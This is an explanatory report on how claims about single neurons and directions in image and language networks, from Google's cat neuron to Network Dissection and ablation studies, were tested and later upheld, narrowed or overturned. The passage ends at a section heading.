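# How often claims about single neurons and directions in neural networks were later revised

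## What a claim about a single unit says, and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples how to do a task, such as recognising objects in photographs or continuing a text. It stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can see from the numbers alone why the network gives one output and not another. Interpretability research tries to find out why. One of its oldest methods is to pick a small part of a network, often a single artificial neuron, and look for the inputs that make it respond.

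Well-known findings since 2012 include a neuron for cats, a neuron for the sentiment of a product review and, in more recent language models, "directions" for truth and for the refusal of harmful requests. Other researchers later re-examined many of these findings with new data or harsher tests, and some claims were revised. How often that happened affects how much we should trust the newest findings, some of which concern the safety of models. Revisions are hard to count because "this is a cat neuron" can mean at least four different things, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute another.

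### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, in many networks after replacing a negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron in an image network receives three numbers that measure fur, floppy ears and wheels. Its weights are 2, 1 and −1, and it subtracts 1 at the end. A photograph of a spaniel supplies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the neuron outputs 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.5. A photograph of a car supplies 0, 0.1 and 0.9; the sum is −1.8, so the output is 0. That output is the neuron's activation for the photograph. (In a real network the incoming numbers rarely have such tidy meanings, which is most of the difficulty.)

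A direction assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer, and an input's score on that direction is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Suppose a picture of a spaniel produces activations of 1.5, 0.2 and 2.0 in a layer of three neurons. On the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the picture scores 0.9 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.5. The first neuron alone is the direction with weights 1, 0 and 0, so any question one can ask about a neuron, one can also ask about a direction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for both, and also for a channel of an image network, which is one neuron copied across all positions in the picture. To find a direction for a concept, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which weights best separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

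Researchers can also interfere with a unit. Ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average value, or removes a direction. Removing the direction above from the spaniel's activations means subtracting 2.5 times its weights, which leaves 0, 0.2 and 0, and a score of 0. Steering adds the direction instead. Adding twice its weights to the original activations gives 2.7, 0.2 and 3.6, and raises the score to 4.5. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations, and the researcher compares the new output with the old one.

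Researchers usually name a unit based on its top-activating examples. They run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and look for what the first ten or twenty have in common. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi describe an early language study in which researchers took the 20 five-word snippets that activated each neuron most and named the concept by eye.

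### Four strengths of claim

Take an invented "dog neuron". Its discoverer ran 10,000 photographs through an image network, 500 of them with dogs, and found a dog in every one of the 20 photographs with the highest activations. Someone who now reports a dog neuron may be making any of these claims:

- *Top-response claim*: the inputs that excite the unit most share a concept.
- *Detector claim*: the unit separates the concept from everything else, over its whole range of activations and on new data.
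- *Causal claim*: changing the unit changes the network's behaviour as the concept would predict.
- *Exclusive claim*: the unit carries the concept alone, or carries nothing else.

Finding dogs in all 20 of the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly establishes only the claim about its top responses. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, and that the neuron's activation exceeds 1 on 1,000 photographs, of which 250 show dogs. The neuron then misses half the dogs, and three-quarters of the photographs that activate it above 1 show something else, perhaps sheep or shag carpets. Its top 20 photographs could still all show dogs. Because dogs are rare, even a neuron active on 90% of the dog photographs and only 5% of the others would be active on more photographs without dogs (475) than with them (450).

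Suppose instead that the neuron does pick out dogs almost perfectly, in these photographs and in new ones, but when the researcher fixes it to zero, the network still labels dogs as well as before. The detector claim is then true, but the causal claim is false. Later layers may not use the neuron, or other neurons may supply the same information. Such duplication is plausible, since Sajjad and colleagues report an analysis of pretrained language models that found 85% of the neurons redundant.

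In a third version, setting the neuron to zero reduces the number of dogs the network recognises from 450 to 300, so the causal claim passes. The exclusive claim still fails on its first reading, since something else in the network must account for the remaining 300. If ablation also halves the number of sheep the network recognises, the exclusive claim fails on its second reading too, because the neuron was also carrying information about sheep.

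The list runs from modest to ambitious claims, but a more ambitious claim doesn't always imply the more modest ones. If a neuron drives the recognition of dogs but also fires at carpets, the causal claim holds and the detector claim doesn't. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims more finely, into six levels that range from "some decoder can read this from the layer" to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. It likewise cautions that the levels are not "a universal chain of logical implications".

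In practice, researchers go wrong by gathering evidence for one claim and stating another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a layer's activations predict the refusals, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions of the test. The researcher has not yet found *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal.

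### Tests that can revise a claim

| Test | What the researcher does | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Looks for the unit in another training run or another model | Whichever claim the original study made |
| Second dataset | Sorts a new collection of inputs by activation | Top-response, detector |
| Full range of activations | Examines middling and low activations as well as the top | Detector; exclusive ("nothing else") |
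| Ablation | Removes the unit and measures what the model loses | Causal; exclusive (both readings) |
| Steering | Adds the direction, or raises the neuron, and watches the output | Causal |
| Random baseline | Runs the same test on random directions, random neurons or an untrained network | All four |

If nobody can find the dog neuron in a second network, the original measurement may still be correct for the first, but any broader claim about networks of that kind must be dropped. A second training run starts from different random weights, so it may not represent dogs in the same place or in any single neuron. Sajjad and colleagues cite a comparison in which different architectures had similar representations overall, but their individual neurons behaved differently.

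The label given to a unit can change when researchers test it on new data. In one case from the same survey, researchers had found a "horse racing" neuron by sorting an existing collection of texts. Other researchers then generated new text to activate it as strongly as possible and found that it responded to racing in general. A neuron in Google's language model BERT seemed to represent a different concept on each of several datasets.

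Neuroscientists had met the problem earlier. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told students a story about "grandmother cells", brain cells that would each stand for one person or thing, and for decades the idea served mostly as a joke or a foil. Then Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other pictures in a set of 87. The paper warned that short sessions "can only explore a tiny portion of stimulus space". A year later Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated from recordings of 1,425 units that such a cell responds to about 0.54% of all the things a person can recognise.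 For an adult who knows 10,000 to 30,000 objects, that comes to between 50 and 150 things per cell. (They regard the figure as an upper bound, partly because the patients saw familiar faces and places, and it assumes that the cells serve to represent objects at all.) A small test set can therefore make a cell look more selective than it is. At a rate of 0.54%, a cell shown 88 pictures, the average for a session, has a 62% chance of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more, so nearly four in five of the cells that respond at all will seem to respond to only one thing. More recently, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* also reported broad tuning. Of 928 cells, 106 responded to a definable region of visual features, and these covered 10 to 15 categories of object each,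 on average.

A short list of concepts, like a short list of pictures, can make a unit look more selective than it is. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) defines a neuron's selectivity for a concept as the strength of its association with that concept divided by the total for all concepts on the list. A neuron with no preference therefore scores 1/2 on a list of two concepts and 1/20 on a list of twenty. Knauer and Rodner applied this measure to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using medical diagnosis codes as the concepts. The highest selectivity across 12 layers of 192 neurons was 0.73, where 1 would mean a response to only one concept on the list, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cell.

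The easiest test is to check inputs beyond those that activate a unit most strongly, but researchers have often skipped it. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". But a person who sees only those three pictures and judges whether a label fits them will also give "animal" a perfect score, because all three show animals. The mistake becomes clear only with the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the neuron. A better score is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 1/2.

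They then tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting correct labels. One check deleted a random half of the labels for a concept, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other added labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases, but only five methods passed. Judging a label on the highest activations alone, as most top-response claims do, was among the methods that failed. An image unit named for the Monarch butterfly has become a standard example of how much the highest activations leave out. In some networks, negative activations also have their own meaning. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron in a translation model that activates positively for present-tense verbs and negatively for past-tense verbs, so a list of its top-activating examples would show only the present tense.

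That translation neuron also passed a steering test: researchers could turn present-tense translations into past-tense ones by changing its value. Being able to read a concept does not guarantee that steering will work. Joshi and colleagues point to work in which a probe read a concept with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

Ablating neurons one at a time may show no effect if other neurons can do the same job, even where removing a group would. Testing every group is impractical, because a layer of 768 neurons, the size BERT uses, already has 294,528 pairs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that ablation also damages a network that was trained with the neuron in place, so it doesn't show whether the network could have learned without one. They also argue that many claims about neurons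 are too vague to fail any test. Their example of a claim that could fail concerns neurons selective for curves. If the network needs these neurons, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects, and lower it more the more selective the neuron is. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a curve direction should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

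A random baseline shows how good a result would look if there were nothing to find. A layer of 1,000 neurons and a list of 500 concepts make 500,000 pairs, so if a pair passes some test by luck once in 10,000 tries, about 50 "concept neurons" will turn up by chance. For ablation, the baseline is the damage from removing neurons at random. Probes need a check too, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and so appear to find a concept that the network never stored. The same applies to newer tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which those directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet the results scored close to those of fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations. A high score on such an evaluation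 is weak evidence for any claim about a unit without the random score for comparison.

### Units with several meanings

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron is polysemantic, the exclusive claim that it responds to one concept and nothing else is false, and the detector claim is often false too.

Neurons that respond to more than one concept can arise in different ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, dogs and trucks. The network could give each concept its own neuron. It could also store dogs along the direction (0.7, 0.7) and trucks along (0.7, −0.7), in which case both neurons respond to both concepts. The concepts are still separate, because the two directions are at right angles and rotating them by 45 degrees would give each concept its own neuron. A researcher who studies directions will therefore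 find one unit per concept, even though a researcher who studies neurons will find that each responds to both.

A more radical possibility is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, in directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two concepts in a single number *h*. If the concepts are dogs and trucks, a dog adds 1 to *h* and a truck subtracts 1. Reading positive values as "dog" and negative values as "truck" works perfectly unless both appear at once, when they cancel and *h* is 0. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, that happens once in 10,000. This way of reading *h* accounts for about 99% of the variation in each concept, and the figure approaches 100% as the concepts get rarer. A linear readout, which can only multiply *h* by a weight and add a constant, never accounts for more than 50%. A poor score from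 a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent. The top-activating examples of *h* would also be misleading, because they would all be dogs and wouldn't show that negative values represent trucks.

If superposition is common, claims that a neuron responds to only one feature should usually be false, even when the neuron's top-activating examples all fit the claim. This expectation is a large part of why researchers moved from neurons to directions, but claims about directions need the same tests.

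### Four outcomes

This report sorts claims into four groups. *Upheld* means the claim held up as originally stated. *Narrowed* means only a weaker version held up: a supposed dog neuron turns out to respond to furry animals in general, or it detects dogs well but ablation shows that the network doesn't need it. *Overturned* means the claim failed, for instance because random directions did just as well. *Untested* means no independent test has been found.

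Whether a later finding upholds, narrows or overturns a claim depends on what was originally claimed. For example, a neuron thought to respond to dogs may later be found to fire at carpets too. If the original claim was only that the neuron's top 20 photographs show dogs, it is still upheld. If the claim was that the neuron is a dog detector, the finding narrows or overturns it, depending on how many carpets the neuron fires at. Untested claims are easy to mistake for upheld ones, since neither have a recorded failure.

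## Cat, face and object detectors in image networks, 2012 to 2017

### The cat and face neurons

The cat neuron came from an experiment by researchers at Google and Stanford, reported in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). They trained a network with nine layers and a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The frames had no labels, and the network learned to reconstruct its input from its own activations while keeping most of those activations small, so any selective response to faces or cats had to come from regularities in the images.

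They then looked for a face neuron, using a test set of 37,000 photographs. These included 13,026 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and random pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, counted every picture above the threshold as a face, and kept the most accurate threshold. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". With the same procedure, the best neuron for cat faces reached 74.8% accuracy on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, and the best neuron for human bodies reached 76.7%.

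Always answering "no cat" produces 10,000 mistakes on that test set, and the cat neuron makes about 7,160. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these are missed cats and how many are false alarms. A neuron that misses half the cats and fires at 12% of the other pictures, for example, would make about the same number of mistakes. Cats made up 35% of the test set, far more than in most collections. If only 1% of pictures showed cats, a neuron with those error rates would be right about 4% of the times it fired.

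Le and colleagues chose the face and cat neurons and their thresholds on the test set, which can inflate a score, but the same search through an untrained network found no neuron that scored above 67.0% for faces or 66.0% for cats. They also trained a network after removing every training image in which face-detection software found a face. Its best neuron scored 72.5% on faces, slightly below the 74% they got by using the best of 100,000 raw image patches as a template. So the original face neuron owed much of its selectivity to the faces in its training data. Even with hardly any faces in its training data, the second network beat guessing by almost eight points. The test faces and the other test pictures came from different collections, so some neurons may have responded to framing or style. Le and colleagues didn't ablate either of the original neurons, so whether the network used them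 for anything is untested.

Press coverage focused mostly on cats. Markoff's (2012) *New York Times* article, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, appeared with a picture of a cat that the network had "taught itself to recognize". Smithsonian Magazine ran the headline *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*. The trade site Datamation quoted Jeff Dean, one of the Google researchers, as saying that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat", and added that it had taught itself 19,999 other items with surprising accuracy. That figure seems to come from a separate experiment, in which Le and colleagues used labels to train the network further on about 22,000 ImageNet categories, so the network hadn't taught itself those categories. It then named the right category 15.8% of the time, a large advance on the previous best of 9.3%.

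Within about a year, Coates, Huval and colleagues published a replication, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). They used three machines to train a similar network of 1.8 billion parameters on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, then trained a much larger network. Andrew Ng worked on both studies and Le helped with the replication, so it wasn't fully independent.

| Concept | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, Le and colleagues | Best neuron, Coates and colleagues (1.8 billion parameters) | Best neuron, larger network (11 billion parameters) |
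|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65% | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 65% | 76.7% | 80.2% (upper bodies) | 74.5% |
| Cats | 65% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Both neurons reappeared, the face neuron stronger and the cat neuron slightly weaker, but the larger network did worse on all three concepts, which surprised the researchers. *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Coates, Karpathy and Ng, found face-sensitive features with simple clustering algorithms, so the effect does not require a huge network. The claim that a network can develop a face-selective neuron without labels has held up. For cats, "detector" was too strong a word, and the evidence supports only the narrower claim that one neuron responds to cats more than to other things.

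### Random directions look meaningful too

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) raised a problem that applied to far more than cat detectors. The researchers looked at the held-out images that most activated a single neuron, as earlier researchers had done, and then did the same for random directions. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, the usual method finds the images with the largest φ(x) · e, where e picks out one neuron. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e with a random vector v.

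The top images for random directions had as much in common as those for single neurons. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, were also related to one another. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations".

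If almost any direction has top-activating images that resemble one another, finding such images for neuron 87 is no evidence that the network treats that neuron differently from other directions. Naming neurons from their top-activating images would then be close to pointless. The face neuron also had an accuracy score, but Le and colleagues had compared it with untrained neurons and image patches, never with random combinations of trained neurons.

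Random directions can look meaningful to someone who sees only the photographs that score highest on them. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Dogs activate only the first, at values from 1 to 3, trucks activate only the second, over the same range, and all other photographs leave both at zero. On the direction (0.8, 0.6), dogs score between 0.8 and 2.4 and trucks between 0.6 and 1.8. The top photographs are all dogs, so it looks like a dog direction. Three-quarters of all possible directions in this layer have only dogs or only trucks at the top. However, (0.8, 0.6) is a poor dog detector, because a threshold low enough to catch every dog also catches most of the trucks. A threshold on the first neuron can catch every dog and no trucks, but its top photographs are also all dogs, so they don't show that it is the better detector.

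The evidence was thin. For the digits, Szegedy and colleagues printed four rows of images for neurons and four for random directions, and judged them all by eye. They did not report how many directions looked coherent, and no outside judges compared the rows blind. Some of the descriptions were also broad enough to fit many different images. They described one neuron as responding to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and with only ten digits, it would be surprising if the images that activated it most had nothing in common. They acknowledged that such images do not explain how a direction behaves on all other inputs.

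### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used outside judges but didn't test random directions. They studied a network similar in design to AlexNet, trained on 2.4 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Although the network was trained without object labels, it relied on objects to recognize scenes. When the researchers removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

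To name the units, the researchers ran about 200,000 photographs through the network and took the 60 that activated each unit most. They covered small squares at about 5,000 positions in each picture and recorded how the activation changed. They used this to estimate the size of the patch each unit responded to, and highlighted those regions. Crowd workers then wrote down what the 60 regions had in common, marked those that didn't fit, and assigned the concept to one of six groups, from colours to whole scenes. The workers also had to reject three pictures with strongly negative scores, which checked that they were paying attention.

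A unit kept its label if more than 75% of the pictures fitted it. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. In the last convolutional stage, 115 of the 256 units didn't detect objects, leaving 141 that did by this count. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, often to different kinds of lamp or to people at different sizes. So the claim that one unit carries a concept alone was already false for buildings, by the researchers' own count. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

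The 75% rule is more lenient than it sounds, because the same worker wrote the label and judged how well it fit, using the same 60 pictures. Those pictures were 0.03% of the collection, so a unit could get a perfect score and still respond to something quite different in the next thousand pictures. A second test provides more interesting evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared the units' active regions with hand-drawn object outlines in 8,220 photographs and reported that many units performed very well. This supports the detector claim for those units, at least in the kinds of scene the network was trained on.

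### Network Dissection, step by step

Crowd workers are slow, and two of them may describe the same pictures differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a labelled dataset, so that a program could count the concepts in a whole layer, change the layer and count again. The method has five steps.

1. **Label the pixels.** Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. One on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
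2. **Set a threshold.** Each unit is a channel, so it outputs a grid of activations for every picture. For unit *k*, the program finds the value *T* that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, across all positions in all pictures.
3. **Draw the unit's mask.** It enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and marks every pixel where the activation is at least *T*. Call the marked region *M*.
4. **Compare the mask with each concept.** If *L* is the region labelled with concept *c*, the score is intersection over union: IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|. The sums run over the pictures with labels of the relevant category (objects, say, or textures).
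5. **Apply the cut-off.** The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The layer's total is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

This is the same ratio that gave "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" a score of 1/2 in the earlier six-picture example, but applied to pixels. It is a harder test than looking at top-activating examples.

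The cut-off of 0.04 is low, however. If a unit's mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, since 77 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 77) = 0.040. More than 92% of the mask then lies on something else. But a much higher cut-off would exclude some units that detect large objects well. If the concept covers 10,000 pixels, even a 1,000-pixel mask that lies entirely inside it scores only 0.1, and 424 of the mask's pixels must fall on the concept for the unit to pass. A unit that finds every car but marks only the wheels also gets a low score. So a unit that barely passes might be a decent detector of a large object or a very poor detector of a small one. Bau and colleagues chose 0.04 for comparing networks, and they report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. The best units score far above the minimum, with some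 detectors for buses and aeroplanes in later networks exceeding 0.25.

Human raters also checked the program's labels. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, they found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 91% of the descriptions written by people and 71% of the program's labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels. Some disagreements were over what to call a pattern, as with a unit that people labelled "windows" and the program labelled "chequered". But the raters saw only the 15 image patches that activated each unit most, so their approval is little evidence of what the unit responds to at lower activations.

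### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used their method of counting detectors to test the claim about random directions. They took the last convolutional layer of the scene network and multiplied its 256 activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*. This rotates the activations without stretching them, so distances between images stay the same. Each of the 256 new units is a random direction in the old layer. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it if it multiplied by the transpose of *Q*.

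The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original. If neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, the two layers should have had about the same number, though perhaps for different concepts. The count fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors dropped in both, and by more in the scene network, which had more to begin with. They also froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The network can therefore classify images almost as accurately when its neurons don't line up with nameable concepts.

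In these layers, the rotation test refutes Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that individual neurons are no better than random directions for finding meaning, but not their observation that random directions have coherent top images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues even found some rotated directions, such as one for heads, that had highly consistent top images but a lower IoU over the whole dataset. These behave like the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the example with dogs and trucks. Similar top images are therefore still weak evidence for naming a neuron, which must also do better than a random direction on a wider test.

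Randomly rotating a layer reduces the number of concepts it has detectors for to about 20% of the original, so a layer with detectors for 50 concepts would still have detectors for about 10. Some of the original neurons presumably pass the test for the same uninteresting reasons as the rotated directions, and the IoU score alone doesn't identify which ones.

### Why neurons might be special

The special status of neurons probably comes from the activation function, the step that replaces negative sums with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that a network applies this step to each neuron separately, so the layer treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. This makes a network more likely to represent concepts along single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes the special status of neurons solely to the form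 of activation functions.

Other tests on image networks agree with the rotation result and don't rely on a list of human concepts. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Their representations matched better neuron by neuron before a random rotation than after it, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation increased. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes even across networks with different designs and training goals. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small image networks either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Those trained towards the axes classified images more accurately,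 which suggests the axes help somewhat. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concluded that a network doesn't need one particular set of axes to reach the same accuracy, which fits the retraining result.

Neurons have a much smaller advantage over random directions in language models. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same kind of rotation to 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model to the most similar unit in another and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. Units also tracked linguistic features, such as correct grammar or the pleasantness of a word, slightly better than random directions did. The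 best rotation they found did far better than either the original axes or random rotations, whereas in image networks the original axes come much closer to the best possible. The results also make it doubtful that activation functions fully explain the advantage, because the team studied a part of the language models where no such function acts on single units, and most of the advantage appeared during training.

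### From a special axis to a reliable detector

A neuron can match a concept better than a random direction does and still be a poor detector. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a privileged axis need not represent a single concept. The rotation test compares how many units pass a low threshold before and after rotation, and the result would be the same if every one of those units also responded to many wrong things. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had already measured how often some of their object units responded to the wrong things, and other researchers returned to the question of error rates from 2018 onwards.

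A neuron's name also depends on the dataset used to assign it. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) ran Network Dissection separately on two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and listed the results for ten neurons. Five got the same or similar names from both datasets, and five got very different ones. The ten may have been chosen to show both outcomes, so this isn't an estimate of how often names change. The names probably differ partly because some concepts are more common in one dataset than in the other. Dogs, for example, have a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k. A name can also become wrong if the network is trained further. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concepts. One unit that had responded to white dogs ended up responding to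 waterfalls.

The claim that a unit encodes only one concept held up worst. *Net2Vec* (2018) used the Broden pictures to test whether a unit in AlexNet encodes a concept fully, without help from other units, and exclusively, without encoding anything else. In many cases, neither was true. For the object detectors of 2014 to 2017, the claim that single neurons line up with concepts better than chance is therefore upheld in the image networks that researchers tested. The idea of one unit for each concept and one concept for each unit is overturned as a general rule.

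## Ablation and error-rate tests of image units, 2018 to 2020

By the end of 2017, researchers had good evidence that units in image networks correspond to objects more closely than random directions do. They knew much less about whether the networks use these units, or how often the units respond to other things. Studies of these questions from 2018 onwards can seem to contradict one another, mainly because they measured ablation damage and error rates differently.

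### Selective units and overall accuracy

If a unit responds to one class of image far more than to the others, one would expect the network to do worse without it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this on three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection), one with 11 layers for thumbnail photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and one with 50 layers for ImageNet. For each unit they computed

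selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and *b* is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. The score is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the unit at all. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose.

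Morcos and colleagues ranked the units by selectivity and by how much damage removing them did. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units mattered no more than the rest. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units "may be misleading" as a way to understand networks.

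The negative correlation between selectivity and damage is weak evidence about object detectors, because almost all of it came from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The later layers, where object detectors mostly appear, showed no correlation. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the result. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing a unit generally does more damage in an early layer, so pooled layers can show a negative correlation even if no single layer does.

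A second reservation is that the formula can misjudge what a unit detects. A unit that responds to wheels will be active on cars, buses and bicycles, so it may have low selectivity for any one class while detecting wheels very well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for such features. The formula can be misleading even for classes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, point out that a unit that is silent on every image except one photograph of a dog gets a perfect 1. Conversely, a unit that outputs about 9.1 for every dog and 8 for everything else separates dogs perfectly, but its selectivity is only 1.1 / 17.1 = 0.06. These flaws probably weaken any correlation between selectivity and damage, but they can't fully explain the results, because Morcos and colleagues got similar ones when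 they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class.

Their main experiment suggests that single units might also matter little because a network that has learned its task well depends less on any one of them. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed more and more units. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

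### The damage to single classes

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average over hundreds of classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations on networks for ImageNet and for 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the drop in accuracy for each class. In the scene version of AlexNet, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up only 1/365 of the test, so those two drops together lower overall accuracy by 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, which on its own lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points.

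For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That figure somewhat overstates the units' importance, because almost any disturbance will lower accuracy on some of the 365 classes and raise it on others, so the worst-hit class will always show a drop. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the random rotation from the earlier work on Network Dissection as a baseline. They rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated it back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but by a tiny margin.

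The researchers could also predict, to some extent, which class removing a unit would damage most. They trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict this class from the concepts or classes the unit responded to, and tested it on two other AlexNets. It picked the right class out of 365 for about 38% of the units. This is better evidence for the labels than the size of the damage is, because it links what a unit responds to with what the network loses when the unit is removed.

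Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom had worked on the original study, responded in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They accepted that some selective units are critical for individual classes, but noted that many are not. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its worst single-class loss had a magnitude of about 0.22, so one ranking accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Both sides were right about their own measurements. Selective units tend to matter for particular classes, but a unit's selectivity is poor evidence that it matters for one.

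How much one unit matters also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half the channels in the last convolutional layer. Removing any one unit then reduced accuracy on the worst-hit classes far less than it did without dropout, and Network Dissection identified far fewer interpretable units in that layer. The information had spread across the layer, and overall accuracy was only 2% lower.

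### A handful of units for each scene

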